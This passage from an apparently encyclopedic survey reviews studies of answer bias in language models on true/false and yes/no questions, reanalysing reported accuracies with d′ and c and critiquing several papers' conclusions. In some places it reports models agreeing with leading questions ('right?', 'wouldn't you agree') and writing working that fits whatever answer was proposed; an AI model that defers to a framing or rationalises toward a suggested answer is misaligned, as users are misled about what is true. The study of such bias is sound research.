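A blogger on the forum LessWrong tried to compare the formats with simpler questions. The plan, *Study 1b Pre-registration*, set out the blogger's predictions before collecting the data. In the original format, the model completed "Apples are (red/blue)". In the new format, it judged whether "Apples are blue" was true or false. The blogger suspected that "red" had been an easy choice because the word often appears near "apples", and predicted that the model would make more mistakes on true/false statements.

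The study also varied how many wrong answers the model had apparently given earlier in the conversation, from none to ten. The blogger expected these wrong answers to mislead the model much more in the true/false format. The first results suggested that the format made little difference and GPT-3.5 mostly answered correctly even after a run of wrong answers.

The blogger then found a bug, described in *I was wrong simulator theory is real*. The software had labelled the earlier wrong answers as system messages, which normally carry a developer's instructions, instead of as the model's own replies. Correcting the labels greatly changed the results for the two-word format. According to *Research report incorrectness cascades corrected*, the model now answered wrongly more than 60% of the time after ten earlier wrong answers, whichever instructions it had received.

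The blogger asked readers to treat the true/false study as retracted. The corrected report covers only the two-word format, so neither prediction about true/false statements has been validly tested. The corrected results still give a practical reason to put each statement in a separate conversation. If a model sees its earlier judgements, a mistake on one statement can affect its answer to the next, so a difference between formats may come from the order of the statements.

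## Accuracy on true forms against false forms

Among studies that score true and false forms separately, results differ on which form models judge less accurately. The true-false accuracy gaps range from −76 to +99 points, and for some models the gap changes sign between tasks or wordings.

### Arithmetic problems and puzzles

In late 2024, Song and colleagues at Iowa State University gave five models 300 school arithmetic problems and 300 deduction puzzles. Each puzzle lists who went where and who carried what, followed by a question such as where the milk was before it reached the bedroom. The researchers added two irrelevant sentences to each puzzle. They followed each problem or puzzle with a question such as "Is the answer garden?" and told the model to reply "true" or "false". They did this twice per item, once with the right answer in the question and once with a wrong one. All five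 models are long out of date, so the scores don't show how current models perform.

| Model | Arithmetic, true forms | Arithmetic, false forms | Puzzles, true forms | Puzzles, false forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0% | 97.3% | 67.7% | 97.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.7% | 96.7% | 16.3% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.7% | 86.3% | 77.3% | 88.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 98.3% | 10.0% | 99.3% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.7% | 37.0% | 36.3% | 45.0% |

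On the puzzles, GPT-3.5 rejected nearly everything and Gemma 7B accepted nearly everything. Their average accuracies, 54.5% and 59.2%, give no hint of this.

Llama 3.2 1B has a different problem. A model that ignores the content but always answers will score about 100 points across the two kinds of statement, whatever its leaning (0 and 100, say, or 70 and 30). Llama's totals are only 85 and 81. Song and colleagues count a missing answer as wrong, and they describe models that stopped midway or never chose, so its low totals probably reflect missing answers. (The 45.0% comes from the paper's full results; its summary table prints 19.3%, which doesn't match the gap reported elsewhere in the paper.)

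### What a model without a leaning would score

Because Song and colleagues drew the wrong answers at random, even a model with no leaning should show a gap. Suppose it works out its own answer and says "true" only if the proposed answer matches. If it solves a share *s* of the problems, it accepts a share *s* of the true forms. It gets nearly all the arithmetic false forms right even when its own answer is wrong, because its wrong number will hardly ever equal the random one. The puzzles have only five possible wrong places, so its wrong answer will match the proposed one about one time in five, and it gets 1 − (1 − *s*)/5 of the false forms right. The expected gaps are therefore

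arithmetic gap ≈ −(1 − *s*)

puzzle gap ≈ −0.8(1 − *s*)

Song and colleagues also posed the same problems as open questions, which gives a value for *s*. GPT-4o solved 92% of the arithmetic problems and 82% of the puzzles, and GPT-3.5 solved 80% and 53%. The next table compares the expected and actual gaps, in points. It includes results for a second version of the prompt, with instructions to solve the question first and then choose.

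| Model | Arithmetic, expected | Arithmetic, actual | Arithmetic, solving first | Puzzles, expected | Puzzles, actual | Puzzles, solving first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −8 | −4 | −4 | −14 | −29 | −15 |
| GPT-3.5 | −20 | −21 | −16 | −38 | −76 | −28 |
| Llama 3 8B | −25 | −13 | −18 | −37 | −11 | −19 |
| Gemma 7B | −41 | +88 | +13 | −51 | +80 | +34 |

GPT-3.5's gap of −21 on arithmetic is what an unbiased model that solves 80% of the problems should show, so it isn't evidence of a bias toward answering "no". On the puzzles, both GPT models had about twice the expected gap. When they solved the problem first, GPT-4o's gap shrank almost exactly to the expected size and GPT-3.5's became smaller than expected.

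Llama 3 8B did better on false forms in every column, but by less than expected, so any lean was towards "true". Differences of a few points mean little, because the calculation makes the doubtful assumption that a proposed answer doesn't help the model solve the problem. Gemma 7B's results differed from the expected ones by far more than that. Random wrong answers should have given it a large negative gap, but it had a positive gap of 80 points or more on both tasks.

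### The same puzzles in different words

Song and colleagues also tried a statement in place of the added question ("The answer of the question is garden"), again with and without the instruction to solve first. With the plain question, the gap on the puzzles was −76 for GPT-3.5 and −29 for GPT-4o. With the question and the instruction, the gaps were −28 and −15. With the plain statement they were −20 and −44, and with the statement and the instruction they were +4 and +2.

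The instruction didn't help everywhere. With the statement, it raised Gemma 7B's gap from +83 to +99, and the model then accepted every true form and 99% of the false ones.

Hit rates and false-alarm rates show what changed in some of these cases:

| Puzzles | *H* | *F* | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, question | 0.68 | 0.03 | 2.34 | +0.71 |
| GPT-4o, statement | 0.56 | 0.003 | 2.86 | +1.28 |
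| GPT-4o, statement, solving first | 0.92 | 0.10 | 2.71 | −0.07 |
| GPT-3.5, question | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.47 | +1.22 |
| GPT-3.5, question, solving first | 0.67 | 0.05 | 2.05 | +0.59 |
| Gemma 7B, question | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.60 | −1.68 |

When given the statement, GPT-4o could tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well whether or not it solved the puzzle first, but the instruction to solve first changed how readily it said "true". The 2.86 is imprecise because it rests on a single error in 300 false forms. For GPT-3.5, solving first changed both how readily it said "true" and how well it told right answers from wrong ones, improving the latter. When asked the plain question, it had not used most of what it could work out.

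Laubrock found a pattern similar to GPT-4o's in models that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. In 14 comparisons between prompts meant to shift the answers, the criterion c moved reliably every time, while sensitivity, d′, did so only three times. Changing the order of the answer options moved c by 0.78 on average and d′ by 0.16. Laubrock concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and the prompt together. Song's figures are consistent with this, so the claim that GPT-4o leans toward "false" is incomplete without the prompt's wording.

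### Final answers and reasoning

In the Iowa State paper, the models' final answers were more accurate on the false forms than on the true forms in 21 of 40 comparisons, one for each combination of five models, two tasks and four wordings. This doesn't support the introduction's claim, listed among the main findings, that models do better when "True" is the correct answer.

The claim fits the paper's other measure, reasoning accuracy, much better. Final-answer accuracy depends only on the model's choice of "true" or "false". Reasoning accuracy is the share of problems on which every step of the model's written working was right, as judged by people trained by the first author. Reasoning accuracy was higher on the true forms in 34 of the 40 comparisons.

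A correct proposed answer probably helps because it gives the model an end point for its working. GPT-3.5 solved 53% of the puzzles as open questions. When given the statement and told to solve the puzzle first, its working was right for 94% of the true forms and 26% of the false ones. It still rejected 96% of the false forms, so for at least 70% of them it reached the right verdict through faulty working. This can happen because the model can reject a wrong answer after reaching any other answer, even an incorrect one.

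Gemma 7B's working on the same version was right for 90% of the true forms and 1% of the false ones, though the model solved only 36% of the puzzles as open questions. It seems to have written whatever working led to the proposed answer.

Comparing the two measures also shows how often a model contradicted its own working. With the plain question, GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 48.7% of the true puzzle forms but accepted only 16.3%, so on at least 32.4% it found the right place and failed to answer "true". Gemma 7B made the opposite error on arithmetic. Its working was right for 45.7% of the false forms but it rejected only 10.0%, so on at least 35.7% it found the correct number and failed to reject a wrong one.

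Models that answer before reasoning could make both kinds of mistake. In one printed example, GPT-4o replies "True" to a proposed answer of 23 eggs per child, calculates that each child gets 9, and concludes that the statement about 9 eggs is true. The example seems to mix up two problems, since 23 fits a problem about cars. It illustrates the mistake but doesn't show how common it was.

### Claims taken from exam items

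The experiments at Iowa State used problems that can be solved by reasoning, whereas AuthorityBench, the benchmark by Khurana and colleagues, mostly tests recall. About 79% of its 110,282 claims come from multiple-choice items in law, medicine and science, and the rest are short claims about general knowledge.

The benchmark's main purpose is to measure how citations affect models, but it also has a baseline without citations. These are the error rates of the seven models on that baseline:

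| Model | Errors on true claims | Errors on false claims | True-false gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 42.2% | +22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 39.9% | +19 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 19.4% | +6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.6% | 21.0% | +3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 11.2% | −1 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 21.5% | −14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 17.0% | −15 |

If every error were a wrong verdict, Gemma 3 4B would have a d′ of 1.04 and a c of −0.32, and Claude Haiku 4.5 would have a d′ of 1.42 and a c of +0.25. These c values indicate moderate biases in opposite directions.

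But the models replied in their own words instead of answering "true" or "false", and another model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each reply contained a hallucination, meaning false or invented content. The judge had the correct label for each claim. If a model replied to a medical claim by saying that the treatment is often right but depends on the patient, the judge might mark the reply as a failure to confirm the claim when it was true, but accept the same caution when it was false. A cautious model would then seem biased towards "false". A reply can also accept a true claim and add a wrong detail, which counts as an error but isn't evidence of bias towards either answer.

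Khurana and colleagues had two researchers label 1,500 of the replies and report 90.7% agreement between annotators. This figure may describe how often the two researchers agreed with each other rather than how often the judge, Qwen3-8B, agreed with them. Even if it does describe the judge, an error rate near 9% could account for a fair part of a 15-point gap if most of the errors fell on one kind of claim.

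The awkward template, "The answer to [question] is [answer]", might also lead models to make corrections. True and false claims both use this template, but corrections lower accuracy only on the true ones.

Adding a made-up citation to a true claim raised every model's error rate, by 3 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and by 22 for Llama 3.1 8B. On false claims, made-up citations lowered the error rates of Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Those three models seem to have treated a citation as evidence against a claim, so they rejected both true and false claims more often. Khurana and colleagues describe a true claim with a made-up citation as the worst condition for every model, but their figures contradict this for DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemma 3 4B. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 24% of true claims with a made-up citation and on 42% of false claims with no citation.

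### Judging what follows from "probably"

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, July 2026) tested 29 models on a task that needs no factual knowledge. The models were told how likely something is and asked whether a conclusion follows. For example, the correct answer is yes if they are told that Savir will probably be at the party and asked whether it is true that he might be there, and no if "probably" and "might" are swapped. The benchmark has 14,320 prompts built on ten valid patterns of inference and three invalid ones.

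Hasan and colleagues also asked every question in a negated form, such as "Is it false that …?", which swaps the correct answers. A model that merely favours the word "yes" will answer "yes" to both versions. They define bias as accuracy where "yes" is correct minus accuracy where "no" is correct, with plain and negated questions weighted equally. The score ranges from −1 to +1.

The table below treats valid inferences as true forms and invalid ones as false forms. Its first four columns of figures use only the plain questions.

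| Model | Valid, "yes" correct | Invalid, "no" correct | d′ | c | Bias with negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 95.3% | 34.9% | 1.29 | −1.03 | +0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% | 2.89 | −1.07 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% | 2.36 | −0.06 | −0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% | 4.05 | +0.03 | −0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67.1% | 88.7% | 1.65 | +0.38 | −0.34 |
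| Granite 3.2 8B | 40.6% | 90.9% | 1.10 | +0.79 | −0.60 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 45.0% | 99.3% | 2.33 | +1.29 | −0.66 |

Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1 32B have almost the same c on the plain questions, but for different reasons. DeepSeek answered "yes" to 95% of the plain questions about valid inferences and got only 9% of the negated versions right. For most of these inferences, it must have agreed both that the conclusion was true and that it was false. Sonnet got 64% of the negated versions right, and its overall bias is small. Its errors on the plain questions came mostly from accepting bad inferences.

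Some of those inferences are understandable. One invalid pattern goes from "probably A" and "probably B" to "probably A and B". Sonnet rejected the conclusion 96% of the time when the premises were about two people at the same party, but only 56% of the time when they were about one person who would probably attend an event and probably give a presentation. Both inferences are formally invalid, but presenting at an event requires attending it, so many people would accept the second one too. Qwen3 14B rejected every such conclusion in the first version and only 4% in the second, whereas a general tendency to say "yes" would have affected both versions.

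The negated questions also have a flaw. Changing "Is it incorrect that …?" to "Is it not correct that …?" lowered Sonnet's accuracy from 78.5% to 17.5%. People who ask "Is it not correct that …?" usually expect agreement, so "yes" is a natural way to accept the conclusion, but it counts as a denial in the answer key. Hasan and colleagues noted this ambiguity and left that wording out of the main scores, but they kept "Does it not follow that …?", on which the models together scored 29%.

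This helps explain why Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B have negative biases in the last column although they hardly lean either way on the plain questions, but it doesn't explain the extreme cases. Granite 3.2 8B said "no" to most valid inferences in the plain form, and it was right 17% of the time on negated questions about invalid inferences, where the correct answer was "yes".

Hasan and colleagues also report a "competence floor", the lower of a model's accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct and its accuracy on questions where "no" is correct. Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5, the score for random guessing. The researchers conclude that most models don't reason their way to these answers, but this conclusion is too strong for some of them. Gemma 4 E2B has a floor of 0.23, but its d′ on the plain questions is 2.33, nearly the same as that of Opus 4.7. It can tell valid inferences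 from invalid ones fairly well but fails to answer "yes" for half of the valid ones. The floor is very good at detecting a bias toward one answer, but a low floor doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could and read only the first word of each answer, so all the results describe models that answered immediately. DeepSeek-R1 is trained to reason at length before it replies, so its strong bias toward "yes" may not appear in ordinary use. Larger Gemma and Qwen models generally had a weaker bias than smaller ones, but larger DeepSeek-R1 models had a stronger one.

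Four models were tested in both this study and AuthorityBench. Gemma 3 4B was much more accurate on true forms than on false forms in both (+22 points in AuthorityBench and +32 here, on the plain questions), and Gemma 4 31B had almost no gap in either. GPT-5.4 mini's gap went from +3 points in AuthorityBench to −22 here, and Llama 3.1 8B's went from +19 to −6, though 14% of Llama's replies here were neither "yes" nor "no".

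### Other benchmarks that report both scores

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shows a clearer reversal. In the study by Hasan and colleagues, it did 16 points better on invalid inferences than on valid ones. But on the hard true/false mathematics problems in *Less Is More* (2026), it got 82.6% of the true statements right and 38.0% of the false ones, a gap of +45 points, with a d′ of 0.63 and a c of −0.62. A specially written prompt cut the gap to +13 points (78.5% and 65.4%) and raised d′ to about 1.2.

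Llama 3.3 70B leaned the other way on the same task. It got at most 37.5% of the true statements right, and almost none with any prompt longer than about two kilobytes, or roughly a page of text. Longer instructions don't remove a model's mathematical knowledge, so ignorance can't fully explain its low scores on true statements. *Less Is More* traces a third leaning, in Gemma 4 31B, to a lack of room for working. The model answered "true" almost every time when it ran out of room. With more room, its scores on true and false statements were balanced, though that test had only 20 problems.

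Lettered options can also produce a gap in accuracy between true and false forms. Chodavarapu showed models statements about where things are in a picture, with "true" as option A and "false" as option B, then swapped them. LLaVA-1.5-7B mostly chose "true" in both orders (74% and 98.5% of the time), while LLaVA-NeXT-7B mostly chose option A (79% and 85%). From the first order alone, both models would seem to have a yes-bias, but the swap shows that LLaVA-NeXT-7B's bias was toward option A.

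Some newer benchmarks separate false claims by type. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) gave models a full court decision and a claim about it. GLM-4.7 wrongly accepted 1.18% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 9.55% of those it didn't mention. Both comparisons use the same true claims, so *H* cancels out and c differs by about 0.48 between the two types of false claim. This difference within one model, using one prompt, is larger than the difference in c between GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 31B on the probability questions.

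In specialist fields, models often do better on false claims than on true ones. On the financial claims in *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (2026), all models scored above 0.85 on false claims and lower on true ones. The researchers conclude that models answer conservatively. That may be so, but a model may also never have read the facts behind a true claim about one company, while a false claim may contain an obvious error. Larger models did better on the true claims, which fits a lack of knowledge at least as well as a bias toward answering "false".

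*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for claims about cause and effect. When the evidence was purely observational, the leading models rejected nearly all the invalid claims, but some also rejected many valid ones. Most correlations don't establish a cause, so a model that has learned to reject causal claims by default will usually be right but will do badly on the valid ones.

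### Gaps that distractors cannot explain

The strength of the distractors affects only the score on false forms, so it can't explain why GPT-3.5 accepted 16% of the correct answers to puzzles when it could solve 53% of them unaided. Yu and colleagues found the same bias toward "no" in other models. GPT-4o's extra 15 points on the puzzles also came from the true forms, and they disappeared when the model solved the puzzle first.

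Gemma 7B's gaps of +80 and +88 are just as reliable as evidence of answer bias, because its random distractors should have pushed them in the opposite direction. DeepSeek-R1 32B and Granite 3.2 8B answered a question and its negation with the same word, and a difference in difficulty between valid and invalid inferences would not produce that pattern.

The gap of +45 for gpt-oss-120b is harder to explain. The false statements may have been unusually convincing, since the set was chosen to be hard, but they can't be the only cause because a different prompt removed more than two thirds of the gap.

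Most of the smaller gaps could come from the statements alone. In the earlier example of a judge whose threshold never moved, hard distractors produced a gap of +24 points and easy ones produced a gap of −14. All seven AuthorityBench gaps are within about a point of that range, including Gemma 3 4B's +22 and Claude Haiku 4.5's −15. Those two models judged claims from the same source, so the distractors can't explain both gaps if they were equally hard for both models. But a distractor that misleads a small model may be easy for a better-informed one, and the judge's treatment of cautious replies could explain the rest.

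## Experiments that change the answer words

Some distractors are easier to reject than others, so most of the smaller true-false gaps could come from the statements themselves. Researchers can rule this out by giving a model the same statements twice and changing only how it answers. "The capital of Japan is Kyoto" is equally hard to reject whether the model replies with "yes" or "no", with a letter, or by picking one of two sentences, so the statement's content can't explain a change in the model's verdict.

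### What each leaning predicts

One change reverses what the answer words mean. For example, researchers can ask a model whether it agrees that a contract clause is valid, then ask in a separate conversation whether it disagrees. "No" rejects the claim in the first conversation and accepts it in the second. Another change keeps the question and swaps the order of the options.

| Leaning | "Do you agree …?" | "Do you disagree …?" | Options swapped |
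|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | More "yes" | More "no" | Same answer |
| Disposition to disagree | More "no" | More "yes" | Same answer |
| Preference for the word "no" | More "no" | More "no" | Same answer |
| Preference for a position | Depends on the order | Depends on the order | Answer changes |

If a model rejects a share *r* of the claims whether it is asked if it agrees or disagrees, it answers "no" to *r* of the "agree" questions and 1 − *r* of the "disagree" questions, so the average is always 50%. Acquiescence lowers *r* and a disposition to disagree raises it, but neither changes the average. A preference for the word "no" pushes the average above 50%.

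The true-false gap splits in the same way. Suppose a model has a gap of −30 points when "no" means false and +10 points when "no" means true. Half the difference, 20 points, is the effect of preferring "no". The average, −10 points, is the gap without that preference, which could come from true forms being harder or from a tendency to disagree. To tell these two causes apart, a researcher needs another comparison, such as a neutral question that names both possible answers.

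These predictions assume that acquiescence means agreeing with the claim about the clause. A model might instead go along with the whole question, answering "yes, I agree" in one conversation and "yes, I disagree" in the other. Its answers would then look the same as those of a model that prefers the word "yes".

### Agreeing and disagreeing with legal claims

Braun set out to find the human kind of acquiescence in five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B and GPT-4o. He used nine tasks built from legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Some need legal judgement, such as deciding whether a contract clause is void. Others are closer to reading tests, such as deciding whether a sentence is a definition. Each of the 7,602 questions came in five wordings, always in a separate conversation and with an instruction to answer in one word:

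- **Neutral:** What kind of clause is this, "valid" or "void"?
- **Yes/no:** Is this clause valid?
- **Agree:** Do you agree that this clause is valid?
- **Negated:** Don't you agree that this clause is valid?
- **Disagree:** Do you disagree that this clause is valid?

In English, models accepted fewer claims under the "agree" wording than under the neutral one, the opposite of what acquiescence predicts. Changing the neutral question to a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model, and the "agree" wording raised it by 29% to 187%. Braun reports that "no" answers also rose under the "disagree" wording, where "no" accepts the claim, for every model except Llama 3.3 70B. He concludes that the models were biased towards the word "no", whether it meant agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

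His published counts do not support that conclusion. For the "disagree" wording, his percentages compare the number of "no" answers with the number of claims rejected under the neutral wording, although answering "no" to a "disagree" question means accepting the claim. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 2,915 English claims under the neutral wording and rejected 479, so if its verdicts had stayed the same, it would have answered "no" to 2,915 "disagree" questions. It did so 1,390 times. His method counts this as a 190% rise from 479, but it is less than half of 2,915.

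The next table converts his English counts into the share of claims each model rejected, whichever word it used. The last column shows the share of "yes" answers across the "agree" and "disagree" wordings combined. This should be 50% for a model with no preference between the words.

| Model | Neutral | Yes/no | Agree | Disagree | "Yes" over both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 33% | 59% | 63% |
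| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 58% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 25% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 62% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 58% | 57% | 49% |

All five models rejected more claims under each of these wordings than under the neutral one, even when rejecting meant answering "yes", as would be expected if they were disposed to disagree. Across the two opposite questions combined, four of them also answered "yes" more often than "no", and GPT-4o was almost even. Calculated the same way, the share of "yes" answers was 43% to 67% in German and 53% to 81% in Polish, so only Mistral Small in German clearly preferred "no".

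Braun is right that many answers were contradictory. Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" to 67% of the "agree" questions and 59% of the "disagree" questions, so it must have answered "yes" to both versions of at least 26% of them. This minimum is between 20% and 30% for all the models except GPT-4o, whose totals could come from consistent answers. The contradictions may come from a preference for "yes", or from models giving too little weight to the "dis" in "disagree".

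The rise in rejections also may not be a bias. The neutral question may have made the models accept too many claims, in which case the other wordings partly corrected them. In one of Braun's examples, a task about confidentiality agreements, Mistral Small made 40 false acceptances under the neutral wording, 48% of the answers, and rejecting more claims improved its accuracy. In another, a task about non-compete clauses, Llama 3.3 70B made only nine, or 2%, and rejecting more claims made it less accurate. Each wording had only one prompt, so a different phrasing of the neutral question might have given a different baseline.

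### "Wouldn't you agree?"

An earlier experiment with opinion questions gave results closer to the human pattern. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 176 two-option questions from American opinion surveys and reworded them to suggest the first option. A question about whether the country was more united or more divided than before the pandemic became "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now …?", and option A changed from "More united" to "Yes". The model answered both versions with a letter, so it never had to write "yes" or "no", and a preference for the letter A could not by itself produce a difference between the versions.

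Six of the nine models chose the suggested answer more often, with increases ranging from 2 points for Llama 2 7B to 19 points for Solar, a version of Llama 2 70B trained to follow instructions. Llama 2 13B chose it less often, by 12 points, and the other two models showed no reliable change. All nine models date from 2023.

Tjuatja and colleagues also tested whether the models reacted to changes that people ignore, such as typing errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo moved 6 points towards the suggested option after the rewording, but scrambled letters moved its answers by up to 29 points, so its small shift is weak evidence of a tendency to agree. Llama 2 70B, its chat version and Solar provide better evidence because they moved 7, 11 and 19 points towards the suggested option, and the typing errors had no reliable effect on them.

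Braun objects to the wording "don't you agree" and "wouldn't you agree" because it is often unclear whether "yes" to a negative question means agreement or disagreement, and because negative phrasing changes how people answer. He therefore tested "do you agree" and "don't you agree" separately. In English, the negative version reduced rejections by 4 to 8 points in all five models. An effect of that size could account for about half of the shifts that Tjuatja and colleagues found, though not for Solar's.

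This sort of phrasing affects more recent models even more strongly. Hasan and colleagues replaced "incorrect" and "invalid" in their probability questions with "not correct" and "not valid", which can sound like requests for confirmation. Claude Opus 4.7's share of "yes" answers rose from 10% to 66%.

### Yes or no against a choice of statements

Song, Yu and Yoon removed the answer words from one of their two formats. In the yes/no format, the model answers a question such as "Is the capital of Japan Kyoto?" In the choice format, it picks one of two statements, such as "The capital of Japan is Kyoto" and "The capital of Japan is not Kyoto". Picking the second statement means the same as answering "no", but the model doesn't have to write "no".

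They define a quantity Δ for each format:

Δ = accuracy where "no" is correct − accuracy where "yes" is correct

This is the true-false gap with its sign reversed, so a positive Δ means the model does better on false forms. The Negative Bias Score compares the two formats:

Negative Bias Score = ½(Δ for yes/no − Δ for choice)

The score runs from −1 to +1, and a positive score means a stronger bias towards "no" in the yes/no format. If weak distractors raise Δ by the same amount in both formats, the subtraction removes their effect. It also removes most of the artefact that arises when the false forms leave out the wrong answer a model favours. A model that strongly favours a third answer should reject both the true and the false form in either format, so Δ is +1 in both and the score is zero.

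The subtraction has a weakness, because a lean in the choice format affects the score as much as a lean in the yes/no format. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several facts, Llama 3.1 8B's yes/no answers were almost perfectly balanced on the facts it knew, with a Δ of +0.01. In the choice format, it strongly favoured the affirmative statement, with a Δ of −0.46. The Negative Bias Score is therefore +0.23, even though the model did not lean towards "no" in the yes/no format.

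### Leaning to "no" without the facts

Song, Yu and Yoon sorted the questions for each model by whether the model had the fact right, had it wrong or lacked it. Three of the seven question sets already consisted of yes/no questions. For these, the model could choose the statement, its negation or "I don't know", and the researchers kept a question only if the model made the same choice with the options in three different orders. The other four sets had short answers, and the model either answered or replied "Unanswerable".

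The table gives the Negative Bias Scores, averaged over the seven sets, and the true-false gaps in points for the facts each model lacked.

| Model | Score, fact known | Score, fact wrong | Score, fact missing | Yes/no gap, fact missing | Choice gap, fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.14 | +0.26 | +0.40 | −63.8 | +15.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.11 | +0.19 | +0.28 | −83.0 | −26.4 |
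| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −5.5 | −13.0 |
| GPT-4o | +0.05 | +0.08 | +0.21 | −27.1 | +15.6 |

Three of the four models leaned to "no" most strongly when they lacked the fact. Song, Yu and Yoon report that the score was positive in 85.7% of the 28 combinations of model and question set where the fact was missing, though the gaps printed in the paper give 23 of 28, or 82%. Four of the five exceptions are Mistral's. The score was also positive in 22 of the 28 combinations where the model knew the fact, so the two cases differed more in the size of the score than in its sign. GPT-4o's score was four times as high for missing facts as for known ones.

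The researchers describe the leaning as a shortcut that models use when they lack the relevant knowledge. Cronbach found a similar leaning in students, which also mainly affected answers they were unsure of, but the students guessed "true" while these models guess "no". Guessing "no" can be reasonable, since most possible claims about an obscure person are false. But a model guessing on this basis should pick the negated statement equally often in the choice format. Qwen did so to some extent, with a gap about a third as large. Llama and GPT-4o leaned towards the affirmative statement instead.

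The option to reply "Unanswerable" showed how many of the "no" answers had meant "I don't know". On true forms about missing facts, Qwen switched to "Unanswerable" for 94% of the questions it had answered "no" and 30% of those it had answered "yes". Its average score for missing facts dropped from +0.28 to about zero, and GPT-4o's from +0.21 to +0.05. However, Qwen also replaced 60% of its correct "no" answers about facts it knew with "Unanswerable".

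Giving the models a passage with the relevant facts also reduced the scores, as expected if the leaning comes from missing knowledge. For missing facts, Llama's score fell from +0.40 to +0.09 and Qwen's from +0.28 to +0.10.

### Reasoning before the answer

Asking the models to reason step by step usually raised the Negative Bias Score, and Song, Yu and Yoon conclude that reasoning amplifies the bias. Their conclusion holds for GPT-4o and Mistral. When facts were missing, reasoning widened GPT-4o's yes/no gap from −27 to −42 points and Mistral's from −6 to −33.

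Qwen's bias score rose even more, from +0.28 to +0.41, although its yes/no gap shrank slightly, from −83 to −79 points. The score rose because reasoning removed the lean towards "no" in the choice format, where the gap went from −26 to +3, but left it in the yes/no format. Llama's yes/no gap shrank from −64 to −54.

These results seem to conflict with those from the Iowa State puzzles, where GPT-4o became much more willing to accept correct answers when it solved the puzzle first. But a puzzle contains everything the model needs, so reasoning leads to an answer that it can compare with the proposed one. When the question depends on recall, reasoning may only reveal that the model can't confirm the claim.

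In one printed example of this, the question was whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto. GPT-4o correctly answered "yes" when it responded immediately. When it reasoned first, it named the author, Matt Cohen, wrote that there was no widely available information about his attending, and changed its answer to "no", treating a lack of evidence for the claim as a reason to call it false.

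### Letters in place of "yes" and "no"

Song, Yu and Yoon also tried keeping the yes/no question and adding the options "(A) Yes (B) No", so that the model could answer with a letter. This weakened the lean towards "no" in most cases and improved overall accuracy for every model except Mistral. They take this as evidence that the lean comes partly from a bias towards the word "no" itself. But "Yes" is option A in their printed example. If it was always first, a bias towards A would also have raised the number of "yes" answers.

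*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) avoids that problem by using each letter equally often for "yes" and for "no". The study measures how models' answers change when a question ends with "right?", which invites agreement. With yes/no answers, 49 models became reliably less likely to agree when the tag was there. 48 of them still did when they answered with letters, so a preference for the word "no" can't have caused that reaction.

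In contrast, the models that had agreed more with the tag showed a much smaller increase when they answered with letters instead of yes or no. Phi-4's increase fell from 24 points to 6, Qwen-2.5-72B's from 16 to zero, and MythoMax's from 32 to 4. Much of these models' apparent tendency to agree depended on having the word "yes" available. Large effects tend to shrink somewhat in any second test, but repeating the yes/no version changed the effects by only 4 points on average.

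### Swapping "true" and "false"

Letters can introduce a leaning of their own, as Chodavarapu found with models that take images and text. His swap of "true" and "false" used 1,218 statements about where things are in a picture, 51.4% of which were true or close to it, judging by the score of a model that always answers "true". Averaging each model's answers over the two orders separates its preference for a word from its preference for a letter:

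| Model | Answered "true" | Chose option A |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86% | 38% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 47% | 82% |
| Idefics2-8B | 60% | 52% |

LLaVA-1.5's bias followed the answer word, with a weaker preference for option B. LLaVA-NeXT's bias followed the option letter, and it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 36% of the statements. Idefics2 gave the same verdict in both orders for 93% and leaned only slightly towards "true".

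The extra training on colours, counts and parts of objects strengthened LLaVA-1.5's preference for "true". After this training, or after training on all the question types together, the model answered "true" to between 92% and 100% of the statements in both orders, and gave the same answer in both orders for at least 94% of them. Training only on questions about position did not have this effect.

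Chodavarapu calls the result an affirmation bias. The swap alone shows only that the model favors the word "true", because no version of the test used "true" to reject a statement. His reading is supported by a second benchmark, which asks whether an object is in the picture and has "yes" as the correct answer half the time. On its hardest questions, the training on all question types raised LLaVA-1.5's share of "yes" answers from 43% to 62%. A preference for the word "true" alone would not have carried over to "yes", although a general preference for positive words could have.

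### Separating the word from the verdict

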